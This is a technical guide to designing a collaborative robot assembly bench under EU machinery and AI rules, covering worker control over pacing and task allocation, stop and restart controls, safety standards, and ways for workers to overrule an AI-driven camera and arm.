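| Who does which task | The worker, by accepting or changing the software's proposal | No specific rule |
| Next job | The worker, among the orders that the supervisor has released | No specific rule |
| Quality verdict | The worker for rejecting a part, the worker and a second person for passing one that the camera failed | No specific rule |

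The employer may choose differently in the last four rows. The worker can reject a part on their own because a wrongly rejected housing costs little and someone can inspect it again, whereas a wrongly passed one may reach a customer.

### Anyone can stop the robot, but nobody at the bench can loosen its safeguards

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation treats stopping differently from every other command. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. With two control panels at the bench, only one person at a time could move the arm, but either could stop it. The selected operating mode overrides all other modes but not the emergency stop, which must work at all times.

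Changes to safety settings are much more restricted. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator makes the change or the machine generates it, including while it is learning. Neither the worker nor the software can therefore raise the arm's force limit to a dangerous level.

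Suppose the arm keeps stopping because the worker's sleeve brushes against it. The worker may be right that this contact is harmless, and a higher force threshold would end the interruptions. But that threshold would also apply when the arm presses a hand against the fixture, and the colleague on the next shift would work under a setting they didn't choose. The worker can slow the arm down, stop it or report the problem. Someone with the manufacturer's responsibilities then has to assess whether a higher threshold is safe.

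The Regulation restricts only changes that could create danger, so an integrator can still let the worker adjust the robot's speed up to the validated limit. Locking every setting behind a supervisor's password would go further than the Regulation requires.

It makes sense to let workers stop the robot but not raise its force limits, because an unnecessary stop loses some output, while an excessive force limit can break a finger. The worker's final say on safety is therefore closer to a veto than to full command of the robot.

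The Regulation does not protect a worker who uses the veto from a supervisor's complaints about lost output, and it does not require that worker's consent to a restart. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, but a different person can then press start. If the team wants a worker's stop to hold until that worker agrees to a restart, it has to put this in the specification.

### What avoiding a machine-determined work rate means for pace

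Under section 1.1.6 of Annex III, manufacturers must eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them to the minimum possible, taking into account ergonomic principles that include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". An integrator who programs the arm to present a housing every 90 seconds should therefore have a good reason for not letting the worker call for it instead, although the section does not ban timed machinery.

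The principle partly fills the gap that AlgorithmWatch criticised, because it also covers software that sets the same pace for everyone. However, an employer can remove the timer and still demand the same pace of 40 housings an hour.

The rest of the production line can also set the pace. If the next station takes a housing every 90 seconds, a worker who needs 100 seconds will soon hold up the line, even though the arm doesn't move until the worker presses the button. A stock of four finished housings between the stations would let the worker fall six minutes behind before the next station ran out. The decision list should therefore record how much slack the worker has, as well as who presses the button.

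Another principle in the same section is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This is a reason not to secure the worker's final say by requiring approval of every movement. A worker who had to confirm each grip and each turn of the arm would formally have complete control, but would have to watch the robot for the whole shift.

### What happens when the worker leads

In the experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, 20 participants and a two-armed cobot filled boards with coloured tiles. Each board had one row for the person and one for the robot, and tiles opposite each other had to match. The researchers compared three arrangements:

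- When the participant led, they chose the order in which to fill the slots, and the robot followed.
- When the robot led at a fast pace, it chose the order and worked one tile ahead, so the participant never had to wait.
- When the robot led at a slow pace, it waited for the participant's tile before placing its next one.

The arm moved at the same speed throughout, and every board had a 90-second cycle. After ten boards in each arrangement, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

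Participants reported less mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when they led than when the fast robot did. The difference was clearest for mental demand (p < 0.001, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments). They also worked faster when they led, taking 6.8 seconds per tile compared with 7.5 seconds when following the fast robot. Slowing the robot reduced mental demand and time pressure, but raised the time per tile to 8.5 seconds. Following the slow robot was still more mentally demanding than leading (p = 0.040), according to the supplementary statistics from van Dijk and colleagues.

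The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of having a choice. When participants led, they could ignore the robot because coloured marks on the board showed them which tile went where, but they had to watch the robot when it led. Some of the benefit may come from not having to watch it. The results for effort and frustration (both p of about 0.03) would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five scales at once. The sample was small and well educated, with 12 of the 20 participants holding at least a master's degree.

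The editorial in *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* (Gualtieri, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025) infers from this study that a lower workload also reduces the risk of injury, because people make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure injuries or near misses.

Gervasi, Mastrogiacomo and Franceschini (2023) tested control over timing more directly in *An experimental focus on learning effect and interaction quality in human–robot collaboration*. Their 42 participants screwed two flanges onto a base while a cobot fetched and positioned the parts, much as at the example bench. Each participant worked through 12 configurations in random order. In half, the arm continued when the participant pressed a button, and in the other half it continued by itself after 25 seconds.

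Without the button, participants found the robot less helpful and less trustworthy, felt less safe and less comfortable, and had a much weaker sense of control. With practice, most of the gap in perceived helpfulness had closed by the twelfth trial, according to the fitted model, but the gaps in perceived safety and sense of control did not narrow significantly. An employer who expects workers to get used to automatic timing may therefore find that they come to see the robot as useful but still feel less safe beside it.

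The same experiment supports giving workers some control over speed. Participants found a faster arm more helpful, but they felt less in control as its speed rose, and less safe at the highest setting. A single speed for everybody would have to balance helpfulness against workers' sense of control and safety.

Physical signs of stress support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Pollak, Paliga and colleagues (2020), in *Stress in manual and autonomous modes of collaboration with a cobot*, had 45 people aged 19 to 28 work with a cobot in two modes. In manual mode, the participant triggered each step by touching a button or a sensor, while in autonomous mode the cobot ran through its sequence by itself. Participants had a higher heart rate in autonomous mode and felt less able to cope with the situation. None of them had worked with a cobot before, so part of the reaction may have been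 unease at an unfamiliar machine moving unprompted. In the experiment by Gervasi and colleagues, control over timing had a significant effect on heart rate variability, but its effect on skin conductance, another sign of stress, fell just short of significance.

### Who should allocate the tasks

The evidence is more divided on who should assign tasks to the person and the robot. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) found that the more authority participants had over these assignments, the less they wanted to work with the robot again and the less fluently the team worked. The researchers had expected people to like partial control best and no control least.

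In one experiment, 24 people each worked in a team with a mobile robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble eight Lego kits. Depending on the trial, the participant allocated all the work, chose only their own tasks, or left all the allocation to the robot. The robot always decided the sequence. Allocating all the work took participants about five minutes, and choosing only their own tasks took about two. The robot's scheduling algorithm can produce a near-optimal plan within seconds.

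The result is a reason not to hand workers a planning problem and call it autonomy. Participants had to assign 16 subtasks to three team members who worked at different speeds, shared two fetching stations and had ten minutes to finish each kit. They were told to be quick and wrote the full assignment on a blank sheet of paper. It is hardly surprising that they were glad to let the robot do it. The experiment is weaker evidence about workers who only want to decide whether to fit the next part or hand it to the robot arm. The participants were also recruited around a university campus and did not have to work under the allocation for months.

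Experiments with simpler choices support letting the worker decide. *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Tausch, 2021), a dissertation published by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, reports that workers' influence over the allocation had medium to large effects on their satisfaction, autonomy, mental effort and control over the process. In one online experiment, 151 people imagined making lollipops with a robot. Either the robot, the management or the participant divided up the eight production steps.

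People who allocated the steps themselves were more satisfied with the process and the division of work. They were also more satisfied with the day's output, although it was 10,000 lollipops in every case. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between allocation by the robot and allocation by management. About 40% of those whose tasks came from the robot thought that the company had decided, which would be true of most factory software. The obvious weakness is that participants chose tasks on a screen but did not have to do them, and a bad allocation could not reduce the output.

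In a laboratory experiment with a real robot, Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022, *How worker influence in task allocation improves autonomy*) had 87 participants manufacture goods under one of three rules: a support system allocated the tasks, the system made an allocation that the participant could revise, or the participant allocated the tasks alone. People who allocated the tasks themselves reported more autonomy and more control over the process, but also more mental effort. Satisfaction with the process appeared lower when participants had no influence. Participants preferred to allocate the tasks themselves or to have the option of adapting the system's allocation.

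Most of this research relies on students and other volunteers, but *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), published by EAPRIL, an association for practitioner research on learning, reports a workplace study with 25 workers. The workers tried a fixed division of tasks with a cobot and one they chose themselves, then answered questionnaires and gave interviews. They liked making the decision themselves. The study is small, but it is some evidence that the preference is not limited to students.

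The disagreement with Gombolay and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that letting the robot take the initiative clearly improved performance in Gombolay's experiment. The lollipop scenario offered no such improvement. People seem to value control over their tasks, but not enough to spend five minutes on a schedule that software can produce immediately.

### What the robot can take over without much loss of control

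Two recent studies help separate the decisions people care about from the functions they willingly give up. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), named after a 1951 attempt to sort out what people and machines each do better, had 26 participants share a physical task with a robot. Position and force were each controlled by either the person or the robot.

When participants controlled both position and force, their median score for their own autonomy was 20.5. It fell slightly, to 18.5, when the robot took over the force, but to 6.5 when the robot took over the position instead. Participants also found the robot more useful when it controlled only the force than when it controlled neither (1.04 against 0.18 on a scale from −2 to 2). This suggests letting the arm at the example bench carry the weight of the housing while the worker guides the housing to a comfortable position.

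The case for giving control to the robot is strongest where precision matters. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared three ways of operating a two-armed construction robot. When operators controlled everything remotely, they rarely succeeded without assistance, because coordinating two arms is difficult. They did better when they identified the target and guided the coarse movements while the robot handled the precise ones. A fully automatic program performed best, but under calibrated laboratory conditions defined in advance. A factory bench is closer to those conditions than a building site is, except when something unplanned happens, such as a housing arriving with a crack in it.

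### Which decisions to leave with the worker

The best-supported choice is to let the worker trigger each step and, where the product allows it, choose the order of assembly. The results of all three experiments on leading and timing favoured the person's control, although the tasks and measures differed. The loss of throughput also seems modest. In the tile experiment, people worked faster when they led, but the fixed 90-second cycle meant that total output was not tested. On a line with little slack, the employer may have to pay for a buffer between stations, which is a better first response than an automatic timer because it leaves the worker's control intact.

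The evidence favours having software propose how to divide the tasks and letting the worker change the proposal. For example, the software at the bench can suggest that the arm hold the housing while the worker fits the seal, and the worker can accept with one press or swap the tasks. This avoids the long planning phase that frustrated participants in the Lego experiment and keeps the influence that people wanted in the experiments by Tausch and colleagues. Scheduling several benches against shared deadlines is better left to software and a supervisor, who can see the whole order book.

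The added mental effort is a reason to keep such choices optional. Some effort may be welcome in a repetitive job, but it can be too much for someone already busy with a difficult assembly. Gualtieri and colleagues include a study of older workers who were positive about cobots but made more errors and took longer when they also had a second mental task. If the worker ignores a proposal, the bench should therefore continue with a safe and familiar division of tasks without requiring an answer, but the arm should still move only after the worker's signal.

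The arm can do the lifting, steady holding and precise positioning, provided the worker decides when it moves and can adjust where it holds the part. None of these experiments tested quality judgments, so the case for letting the worker reject a part rests mainly on the worker's ability to see defects that the camera misses.

None of the laboratory experiments followed people through weeks of production. Workers may tire of pressing a button 300 times a shift, or start accepting proposals without checking them. The team should treat the decision list as provisional and review it with the workers after the first month or two, when the workers know which choices they use and which only slow them down.

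## Designing the controls that stop and restart the robot

The decision list lets anyone at the example bench stop the arm and leaves the restart to the worker, or to a technician after a fault. To build this, the integrator must decide what triggers each stop, whether the motors stay powered afterwards, and what must happen before the arm moves again. If these choices are poor, pressing the stop button can make the arm drop the housing, or restarting can be so tedious that workers are reluctant to press the button.

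### Four kinds of stop

A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete halt, for example at the end of a shift. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation then requires the control system to cut the energy to the actuators, the motors and cylinders that move the machine. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive explains that a fault in the control system could otherwise set the arm moving again. The guide is still useful because the rules on stopping and starting are worded almost identically in the Directive and the Regulation. A guide to the Regulation is due in the last quarter of 2026, but only draft chapters were available in October, according to IBF Solutions.

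An operational stop halts the arm but leaves the power on, so that work can resume quickly. Because a control fault could then start the arm, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill.

An emergency stop lets a person avert danger when the other safeguards have failed. Pressing the button latches it, and the stop command lasts until someone deliberately releases the button.

A safeguard triggers a protective stop when, for example, a scanner detects a leg or the arm's sensors register a collision. Every industrial robot needs an input for such safeguards that is separate from its emergency stop input, according to *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) based on earlier editions of the robot standard.

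The worker at the bench would use the operational stop most often. Someone who wants a closer look at a scratch, for example, needs the arm to hold still for ten seconds. If the only button within reach is the emergency stop, the worker has to unlock, reset and restart the robot after every look, and may soon stop checking. Annex III sets conditions for operational stops but does not require one, so the team has to write a "wait" button into the specification.

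Using the emergency stop to pause the robot also wears the button out. DGUV says engineers may leave the button's mechanism out of their failure calculation if it will be operated no more than 6,500 times. Over a service life of 20 years, that is 325 times a year, or about once a day. If workers pressed it five times a shift, with two shifts a day and 300 working days a year, they would reach that limit in a little over two years.

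### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- In category 0, the control system cuts power to the motors at once, and mechanical brakes stop the arm.
- In category 1, the motors slow the arm down under control and lose their power once it stands still.
- In category 2, the motors slow the arm down and keep their power.

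A normal stop has to be category 0 or 1 because the law requires it to cut the energy. An operational stop is category 2. A protective stop can be any category, but category 2 is acceptable only if a safety function monitors the standstill. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a manual from the cobot maker Doosan Robotics, follows this pattern. The user can set the emergency stop to cut power immediately or after a controlled stop. The protective stop has both of these settings and a third that leaves the power on.

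A category 0 emergency stop does not rely on the drive electronics to slow the arm, but the hard braking wears the brakes, which makes the robot less safe over time. In a category 1 stop, the motors stop the arm and the brakes then only have to hold it. However, the electronics that do the braking are not normally built as safety components, and if they failed during the stop, the arm could coast or even speed up. DGUV considers this unlikely, since a fault in the drives would usually show up during production, but still calls for a reliable timer that cuts the power after a set interval whatever the drives are doing. Newer controllers can also check that the arm is slowing down as planned.

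Category 1 with such a timer is a reasonable emergency stop for the example bench. The arm's stopping distance depends on its load, speed and reach, so somebody has to measure it on the finished bench.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

Some grippers need compressed air or electric current to stay closed. If the emergency stop shuts off everything, the gripper opens and drops a 3 kg housing on whatever is below. Under Annex III, the machine must not drop anything it holds, whether the cause is an emergency stop, a control fault, a power cut or an interrupted network connection.

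The European Commission lists several remedies, including clamps and check valves that act when the power fails, and energy stored in a spring or air reservoir. It also allows certain components to stay powered after an emergency stop if this prevents parts from falling. For the bench, a spring or check valve is better than a live circuit because it also works in a power cut.

A gripper that stays closed without power holds a trapped finger as firmly as it holds a housing, so it needs a manual release that a person can operate with one hand, ideally while the housing rests on the fixture.

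A similar problem arises when a hand is caught between the arm and the fixture. Cutting the power closes the brakes, which hold the arm in place and keep the hand trapped. For this reason, Annex III requires the emergency stop, where necessary, to trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. The European Commission's example is opening the point where a body part is caught. EU-OSHA's OSHwiki suggests that the robot may reverse after a collision so that the operator can get free.

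When the arm at the bench detects contact, it could back off a few centimetres along the path it came by, since that space was free a moment earlier. If the reversal fails, somebody has to move the arm without its motors, usually by releasing the brakes. The arm may then sink under its own weight, so the rescuer should support it before releasing them. Part 1 of the 2025 robot standard has a section on movement without drive power and another on explaining it in the instruction handbook, according to the contents list in the Slovak standards office's edition.

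Annex III also requires instructions for the "immediate and gentle rescue" of people. These will not help much if the release lever is in a locked cabinet and nobody on shift has the key. The survey data link cobots with more working alone, so the integrator should put the release where a trapped worker can reach it with the free hand.

If a cobot installation includes a cage, people need a way out of it. DGUV recommends doors that open from the inside wherever people could otherwise be trapped. Annex III requires a means of calling for help if the design cannot prevent someone from being shut in.

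### Where the stop controls go and what they stop

The stop control at each workstation takes priority over the start controls so that a colleague's start command cannot cancel the worker's stop. The stop also has to work if the start button jams in the pressed position.

Controls must be easy to see, identify, and use without hesitation or delay. They should be outside the danger zone unless safety or the task requires them inside it, as with an emergency stop or a teach pendant (the handheld unit for programming a robot). Emergency stops are usually red on a yellow background and must be sturdy enough to withstand a hard hit.

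The worker at the bench often holds a housing with both hands. Where both hands may be caught, the European Commission suggests a foot-operated emergency stop or a bar that another part of the body can press. A bar at knee height would suit the bench. There would also be an ordinary button on each side and another behind the arm, where technicians approach it.

The "wait" button should also be physical. For touchscreens, the European Commission recommends that the software display the chosen action and ask for confirmation before sending a signal to the machine. This is sensible for a start command, but a worker should not have to confirm a stop.

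The stop controls must also stop any other equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. At the bench, this could be a powered clamp in the fixture or a conveyor that delivers housings. Larger plants can have separate stops for separate zones, but signs must show what each button covers, and a running zone must not endanger people in a stopped one.

Before starting the machine, the operator must be able to see that nobody is in the danger zone, if necessary with mirrors or a camera. Alternatively, the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, Annex III allows a warning signal that gives people time to leave or to stop the machine from starting. DGUV advises against relying on such signals in large installations, because employees find them annoying and eventually ignore or disconnect them. The example bench is small enough to see at a glance,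 so it should not need a warning signal.

### Modes and enabling devices

When the factory introduces a new housing, a trained setter has to stand beside the arm and teach it new positions, possibly with a scanner switched off. A lockable selector or an access code can reserve this teaching mode for setters. The emergency stop works in every mode, including this one.

In a mode that disables a safeguard, the selector must also do the following:

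- block all other modes;
- allow dangerous movements only while someone keeps actuating a control;
- allow them only under reduced risk, for instance at low speed, and prevent one movement from setting off a dangerous sequence;
- prevent the machine's own sensors from triggering a dangerous movement.

If the design cannot meet all of these conditions, other built-in protection has to make the setter's working area safe. Training and warning signs alone are not enough, according to the European Commission.

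The control that the setter holds is usually an enabling device with three positions. The robot can move only while the setter holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it. After a hard squeeze, the switch must not enable movement again as it passes back through the middle position.

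An enabling device only permits movement, and the setter needs a second control to make the robot move. DGUV points out that this second control does not have to meet the same reliability requirements as the enabling device, so a fault in it can make the arm move as soon as the setter presses the enabling device. Setters should learn about this in their training. A second person who has to be in the danger zone also needs protection, such as another enabling device.

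The usual speed limit for setting work is 250 mm per second. DGUV normally expects no more than a bump at this speed, but recommends going slower where the arm could crush or shear something. A faster mode for testing programs requires an additional button press and a protected position for the setter. This mode ends if nobody uses the enabling device for five minutes.

### Hand guiding

*Be on guard for cobot safety* (Robinson, 2023) explains that the 2011 edition of the robot standard required a local emergency stop, a three-position enabling device and a monitored speed limit for hand guiding. EU-OSHA's OSHwiki adds that the operator needs a clear view of the robot's movements and the shared space, and that neither the guiding device nor the operator's posture may create new hazards. A handle that forces the worker to lean under the robot's raised arm would not meet this last requirement.

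Many arms calculate the force they need to hold themselves up, and an arm set for an empty gripper may sink when it is carrying a 3 kg housing. Annex III requires that a stopped part does not drift from its position, or that any drift is harmless. The integrator should therefore check what happens when the worker lets go while a housing is in the gripper.

The arm may return to automatic operation after the operator leaves the space. OSHwiki treats the switch between autonomous and collaborative operation as safety-critical, so the safety control system has to manage it.

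### Wireless and unplugged pendants

A wireless teach pendant lets the setter walk around the bench, but the connection can fail. Annex III requires that a lost or faulty connection not create danger. In practice, the arm should stop if it loses contact with a pendant that someone is using to control it.

Mobility also lets the setter operate the arm from a bad position, such as between the arm and a wall. The European Commission expects the risk assessment to cover this.

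According to DGUV, even a wireless pendant needs a fully effective emergency stop in red and yellow. Once the pendant is switched off or unplugged, someone in danger may still press its red button, which no longer works. Storing inactive pendants out of reach prevents this. Unplugging a wired pendant also breaks the emergency stop circuit and halts the whole installation, so plants that move one pendant between robots use a temporary bypass, which should end automatically after a few minutes.

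### Deliberate restart and automatic resumption

Guidance on restarting appears to conflict. One passage in EU-OSHA's OSHwiki allows a robot to resume autonomous operation after a stop only when the operator deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space. Another allows a robot in monitored standstill to continue as soon as the operator leaves. Computer & Automation's *The four methods of human-robot collaboration* allows the robot to continue either automatically or after someone acknowledges the stop.

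The two passages are consistent if they apply to different stops. The strict one directly follows a sentence about failures of safety functions, and a robot that stopped because its protection failed should not start again by itself. During a monitored standstill, the protection is working as intended and the robot is pausing within an automatic cycle that somebody has already started.

Annex III requires a deliberate restart unless a machine in automatic mode can restart without danger. The European Commission interprets this condition to mean that the necessary protection must be in place and working correctly. As an exception, it also accepts designs in which a movement starts when a person leaves a sensor's field. Workers on machines with short cycles then do not have to press a button repeatedly, but these designs need additional protection against unexpected starts.

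Automatic resumption is safe only if the control system can detect whether anyone is anywhere in the danger zone. A light curtain at the edge detects someone crossing it but not someone standing behind it. If two people walk in and one walks out, a simple system may start the arm with the other still inside. DGUV therefore accepts automatic resumption only where nobody can be in the danger zone undetected. This requires either scanners that monitor the entire zone or a zone no more than 600 mm high and 1,000 mm deep, with gaps of at most 75 mm between it and the safeguard. These dimensions come from the rules for presses.

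At the example bench, a scanner could monitor the area where the arm fetches housings. If a colleague walked through, the arm would stop, then resume fetching once the scanner showed that the area was empty. The arm should still bring a housing to the worker only after the worker presses the button, as the decision list requires.

Restarting the robot after a collision should require a deliberate action. A force sensor can detect that the arm has hit something, but the force can drop while the worker's hand is still in the way. The Doosan Robotics manual describes a "nudge" function for resuming work after a protective stop. If a push on the arm can restart it, the integrator has to make sure that an accidental push cannot.

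### The difference between reset and start

A reset allows the control system to return a safeguard to normal, while a start command sets the arm in motion. Keeping them separate gives the worker a chance to notice a mistake before anything moves. Similarly, unlocking the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.

DGUV says the reset button should be outside the danger zone, where nobody inside can reach it and the operator has a good view of the zone. The operator has to check that everyone is out before pressing it. If equipment blocks the view, the operator may have to press several reset buttons in sequence, each from a position with a view of a different part of the zone. The control system should also detect a button that is jammed or taped down.

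Car manufacturers use personal padlocks for large installations that nobody can see into completely. Everyone who enters puts a lock on the switch at the door, and the robot cannot start until every lock is removed, so each person inside can veto a restart. A small open bench doesn't need these locks in normal production, but a technician working behind the arm would benefit from putting one on the main switch. Annex III requires a lockable switch for cutting off the energy if reconnecting it could endanger someone.

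### What the 2025 robot standards changed

A performance level, from a to e, expresses how reliably a safety function must work. It depends partly on the average probability of a dangerous failure. Level c corresponds to between one and three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d to between 0.1 and one.

The 2011 edition of EN ISO 10218 required all safety functions to meet level d and to keep working after a single fault. The 2025 edition largely replaces this with a default level for each function, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the international robotics committee. The default is d for protective stops, enabling devices and the 250 mm per second speed limit, but only c for the emergency stop.

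The emergency stop can be less reliable than the scanner, probably because the scanner protects people many times a day, while the emergency stop is a backup. A firm can still choose a more reliable one. Doosan Robotics rates its robot's emergency stop at level e, above the level d of its protective stop.

The level applies to the complete chain from the sensor to the motors, so the integrator adds up the failure rates of its parts. In DGUV's example of an emergency stop, the safety controller contributes 0.01 dangerous failures per million hours and the robot 0.1, for a total of 0.11, which is within level d. Doosan's protective stop alone contributes 0.463, which leaves about 0.54 for the scanner and the safety controller. A cheap sensor can push the total over that limit, and the installation then falls below level d even though the arm alone meets it.

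Designers can deviate from a default level if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. For complete installations, the defaults are in an annex to Part 2. IBF Solutions calls this annex informative, meaning explanatory, while the switch manufacturer IDEC calls it normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. This makes little practical difference, because a designer who uses neither the default nor the risk assessment has no basis for the chosen level. The equivalent annex in Part 1, which covers the robot itself, is normative.

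Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few, and that every robot manufacturer has gaps to close. One addition is a safety function for normal stops, which should halt the robot without releasing the load. According to IBF Solutions, it is partly meant to discourage people from misusing the emergency stop. IDEC also lists new sections on local control, remote control and a single point of control. These matter if a supplier's technician can log in to the robot from elsewhere, because the worker at the bench has to be sure that nobody can start the arm remotely.

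Very weak robots now form a separate Class I, for which level b is usually enough. An arm that carries 3 kg housings at production speed is very likely in Class II, like the vast majority of industrial robots.

If a bench comes under the Machinery Regulation, following the standard is not enough to show that it complies. In the Slovak edition, the table linking the clauses of Part 1 to legal requirements refers to the old Directive, which dealt with power supply failures. The Regulation extends the same requirement to the communication network. Until an updated table covers network failures, the integrator should show separately that the bench stays safe when the network fails. One way is to unplug the network cable during a movement and check that the arm stops, keeps hold of the housing and does not restart by itself when the connection returns.

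### Robots already in use

The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) sets minimum requirements, similar to the rules for new machines, for the equipment that employers provide. Equipment must start only through deliberate action on a control, except when a restart is part of an automatic device's normal cycle. Each workstation must have a stop control that takes priority over starting, and the equipment must have a clearly identifiable way to disconnect all energy sources.

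The Directive is less strict about emergency stops, which it requires only "where appropriate", depending on the hazards and the normal stopping time. An employer still cannot remove the emergency stop from a cobot on this basis, because equipment that workers first received after 1992 must comply with the product laws that apply to it, and the employer must keep it compliant throughout its working life. The Directive's minimum requirements apply where no product law does or where one applies only in part.

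If safety depends on how the equipment is installed, a competent person has to inspect it before first use and again after every move to a new location. This rule applies to the example bench because rolling the table half a metre could put the stop button behind a pillar. The equipment also needs a special inspection after any modification, accident or long period out of use that could have made it unsafe. The employer has to record the results.

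### The stop and restart chain at the example bench

The table combines these choices into one possible design.

| What happens | Arm and gripper | Power to the motors | What it takes to move again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker presses "wait" | The arm stops and the gripper holds | Stays on, with monitored standstill | The worker presses "continue" |
| A colleague enters the fetching area | The arm stops and the gripper holds | Stays on, with monitored standstill | Nothing, once the scanner shows that the whole area is empty |
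| The arm touches the worker | The arm stops and backs off, and the gripper holds | Stays on, with monitored standstill | The worker moves clear, then presses reset and start |
| The worker presses the normal stop | The arm stops and the gripper holds | Off once the arm stands still | The worker checks the area and presses start |
| Someone presses an emergency stop | The arm, clamp and conveyor stop, and the gripper holds | Off once the arm stands still, or when the timer runs out | Someone unlocks the button, then the worker presses reset and start |
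| The power or network fails | The brakes close and the spring keeps the gripper shut | Off | The supply returns, then the worker presses reset and start |
| A safety function fails | The arm stops and the gripper holds | Off | A technician repairs the fault, then resets and starts the bench |

Suppose the arm lowers a housing onto the worker's left hand. The force sensor registers the contact, and the arm stops and backs off. If it does not back off, the worker presses the knee bar, which cuts the power and locks the brakes. The worker then operates the brake release on the near side of the arm with the right hand, while the fixture takes the weight of the housing. The robot does not restart until someone unlocks the bar, presses reset and presses start.

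Fetching parts is the only movement the robot resumes without a person's decision. If the worker dislikes even that, the integrator can require a button press for it, though this adds some waiting whenever somebody walks past.

### Common faults and how to recognise them

Many faults in the stop and restart chain show up in everyday work before anyone gets hurt:

- The stop button is out of reach. Workers lean across the arm's path to get to it, or hold the arm back by hand. The button may also have been within reach on the drawing and then disappeared behind a stack of parts boxes.
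- The emergency stop serves as the pause button. The robot's log shows several emergency stops per shift without any incidents, and the button feels loose or no longer latches properly.
- The stop covers the arm but not the tool. After someone presses the button, the gripper still opens or closes, the clamp moves, or the conveyor pushes another housing into the one that is waiting.
- Stopping releases the load. Housings have dents that nobody can explain, or the arm sinks slightly each time the power goes off.
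- The robot restarts too easily. It moves when someone unlocks the emergency stop, when the power returns, or when one of two people leaves the scanner's field. A worker leaning on the touchscreen can start it.
- Someone has defeated the reset. There is tape over the button, or a person inside the danger zone can reach it. DGUV considers it more sensible to design machines so that people have no motive to bypass the protection, so the team should find out what made the reset such a nuisance.
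- A dead pendant is lying on the bench. Its red button looks ready to use, but pressing it has no effect.
- Everyone knows the access code for the setting mode. The code is on a sticky note beside the screen, and the selector is still in setting mode when production begins.

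## Keeping workers able to overrule a robot that uses AI

Most of the bench's stop controls depend on someone noticing that the robot is about to do the wrong thing. This is fairly easy with a fixed program, because the arm makes the same movements 300 times a shift and any departure stands out. It is harder when the robot uses software for perception, planning or judgment. If the camera at the example bench mistakes a cracked housing for a sound one, the arm carries it to the good stack with its usual motion, so a worker can't detect the mistake from the way the arm moves.

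To overrule a robot that uses AI, a worker has to know what it has decided or is about to do, recognise that this is wrong, and have the time and authority to reverse it. Designers can easily overlook the need for time. Suppose the arm takes four seconds to move a passed housing to the stack, and the worker can reject the housing only until the gripper opens. A worker who needs eleven seconds to inspect a housing cannot reject it in time. If passed housings instead go first to a tray that holds ten, and the bench finishes one every 90 seconds, the worker has 15 minutes to change the verdict.

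### The abilities in Article 14, applied to the bench

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. It does not apply directly to the bench's camera or arm, but it is still a useful checklist. It lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions.** A card beside the screen could list the defects that the supplier trained the camera to find, those it often misses, and conditions such as glare that make it less accurate. If the training images showed only scratches and dents, the worker should know that the camera may not recognise a hairline crack.
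- **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning in the induction course will soon fade. The screen could show photographs of faulty housings that the camera passed last month.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A green tick looks the same whether the camera was almost certain or nearly failed the part. The screen can instead outline any suspicious area and show how close the score came to the limit. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such housings are sound, unless somebody has compared the scores with inspected parts.
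- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** The worker needs a "reject" button and a way to switch the verdicts off for a whole batch, for example when housings from a new foundry have a duller surface and the camera fails every third one. The arm must be able to carry on without verdicts by putting everything in an inspection tray. Otherwise, switching off the camera means stopping production, and few workers will do it.
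- **Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.** The stop controls do this for the arm. The task software needs a pause as well, or it will go on assigning orders to a bench that has stopped.

Article 14 gives these abilities to whoever the employer assigns to oversight. That person does not have to be the worker at the bench, and a quality engineer watching a dashboard on another floor could fill the role. The article is also meant to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a cracked housing may involve none of these. If the worker is to have the final say over the verdict, the project team's decision list has to name the worker.

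### Showing what the robot will do next

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to communicate its planned actions to operators, where relevant, in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". It also requires that the information needed to control a machine not overload the operator. A robot that announced and explained every movement would meet the first requirement but give the operator too much information.

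One solution is to show workers the robot's next movement every time, but give a reason only when the robot departs from its routine. Two seconds before the arm moves, a projector could light up the spot where it will put the next housing. If the arm is going to hold the housing lower than usual, a screen could also show that the previous one touched the fixture. The reason should come from values that the planning software used, because a text generator attached to the robot can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why the arm moved.

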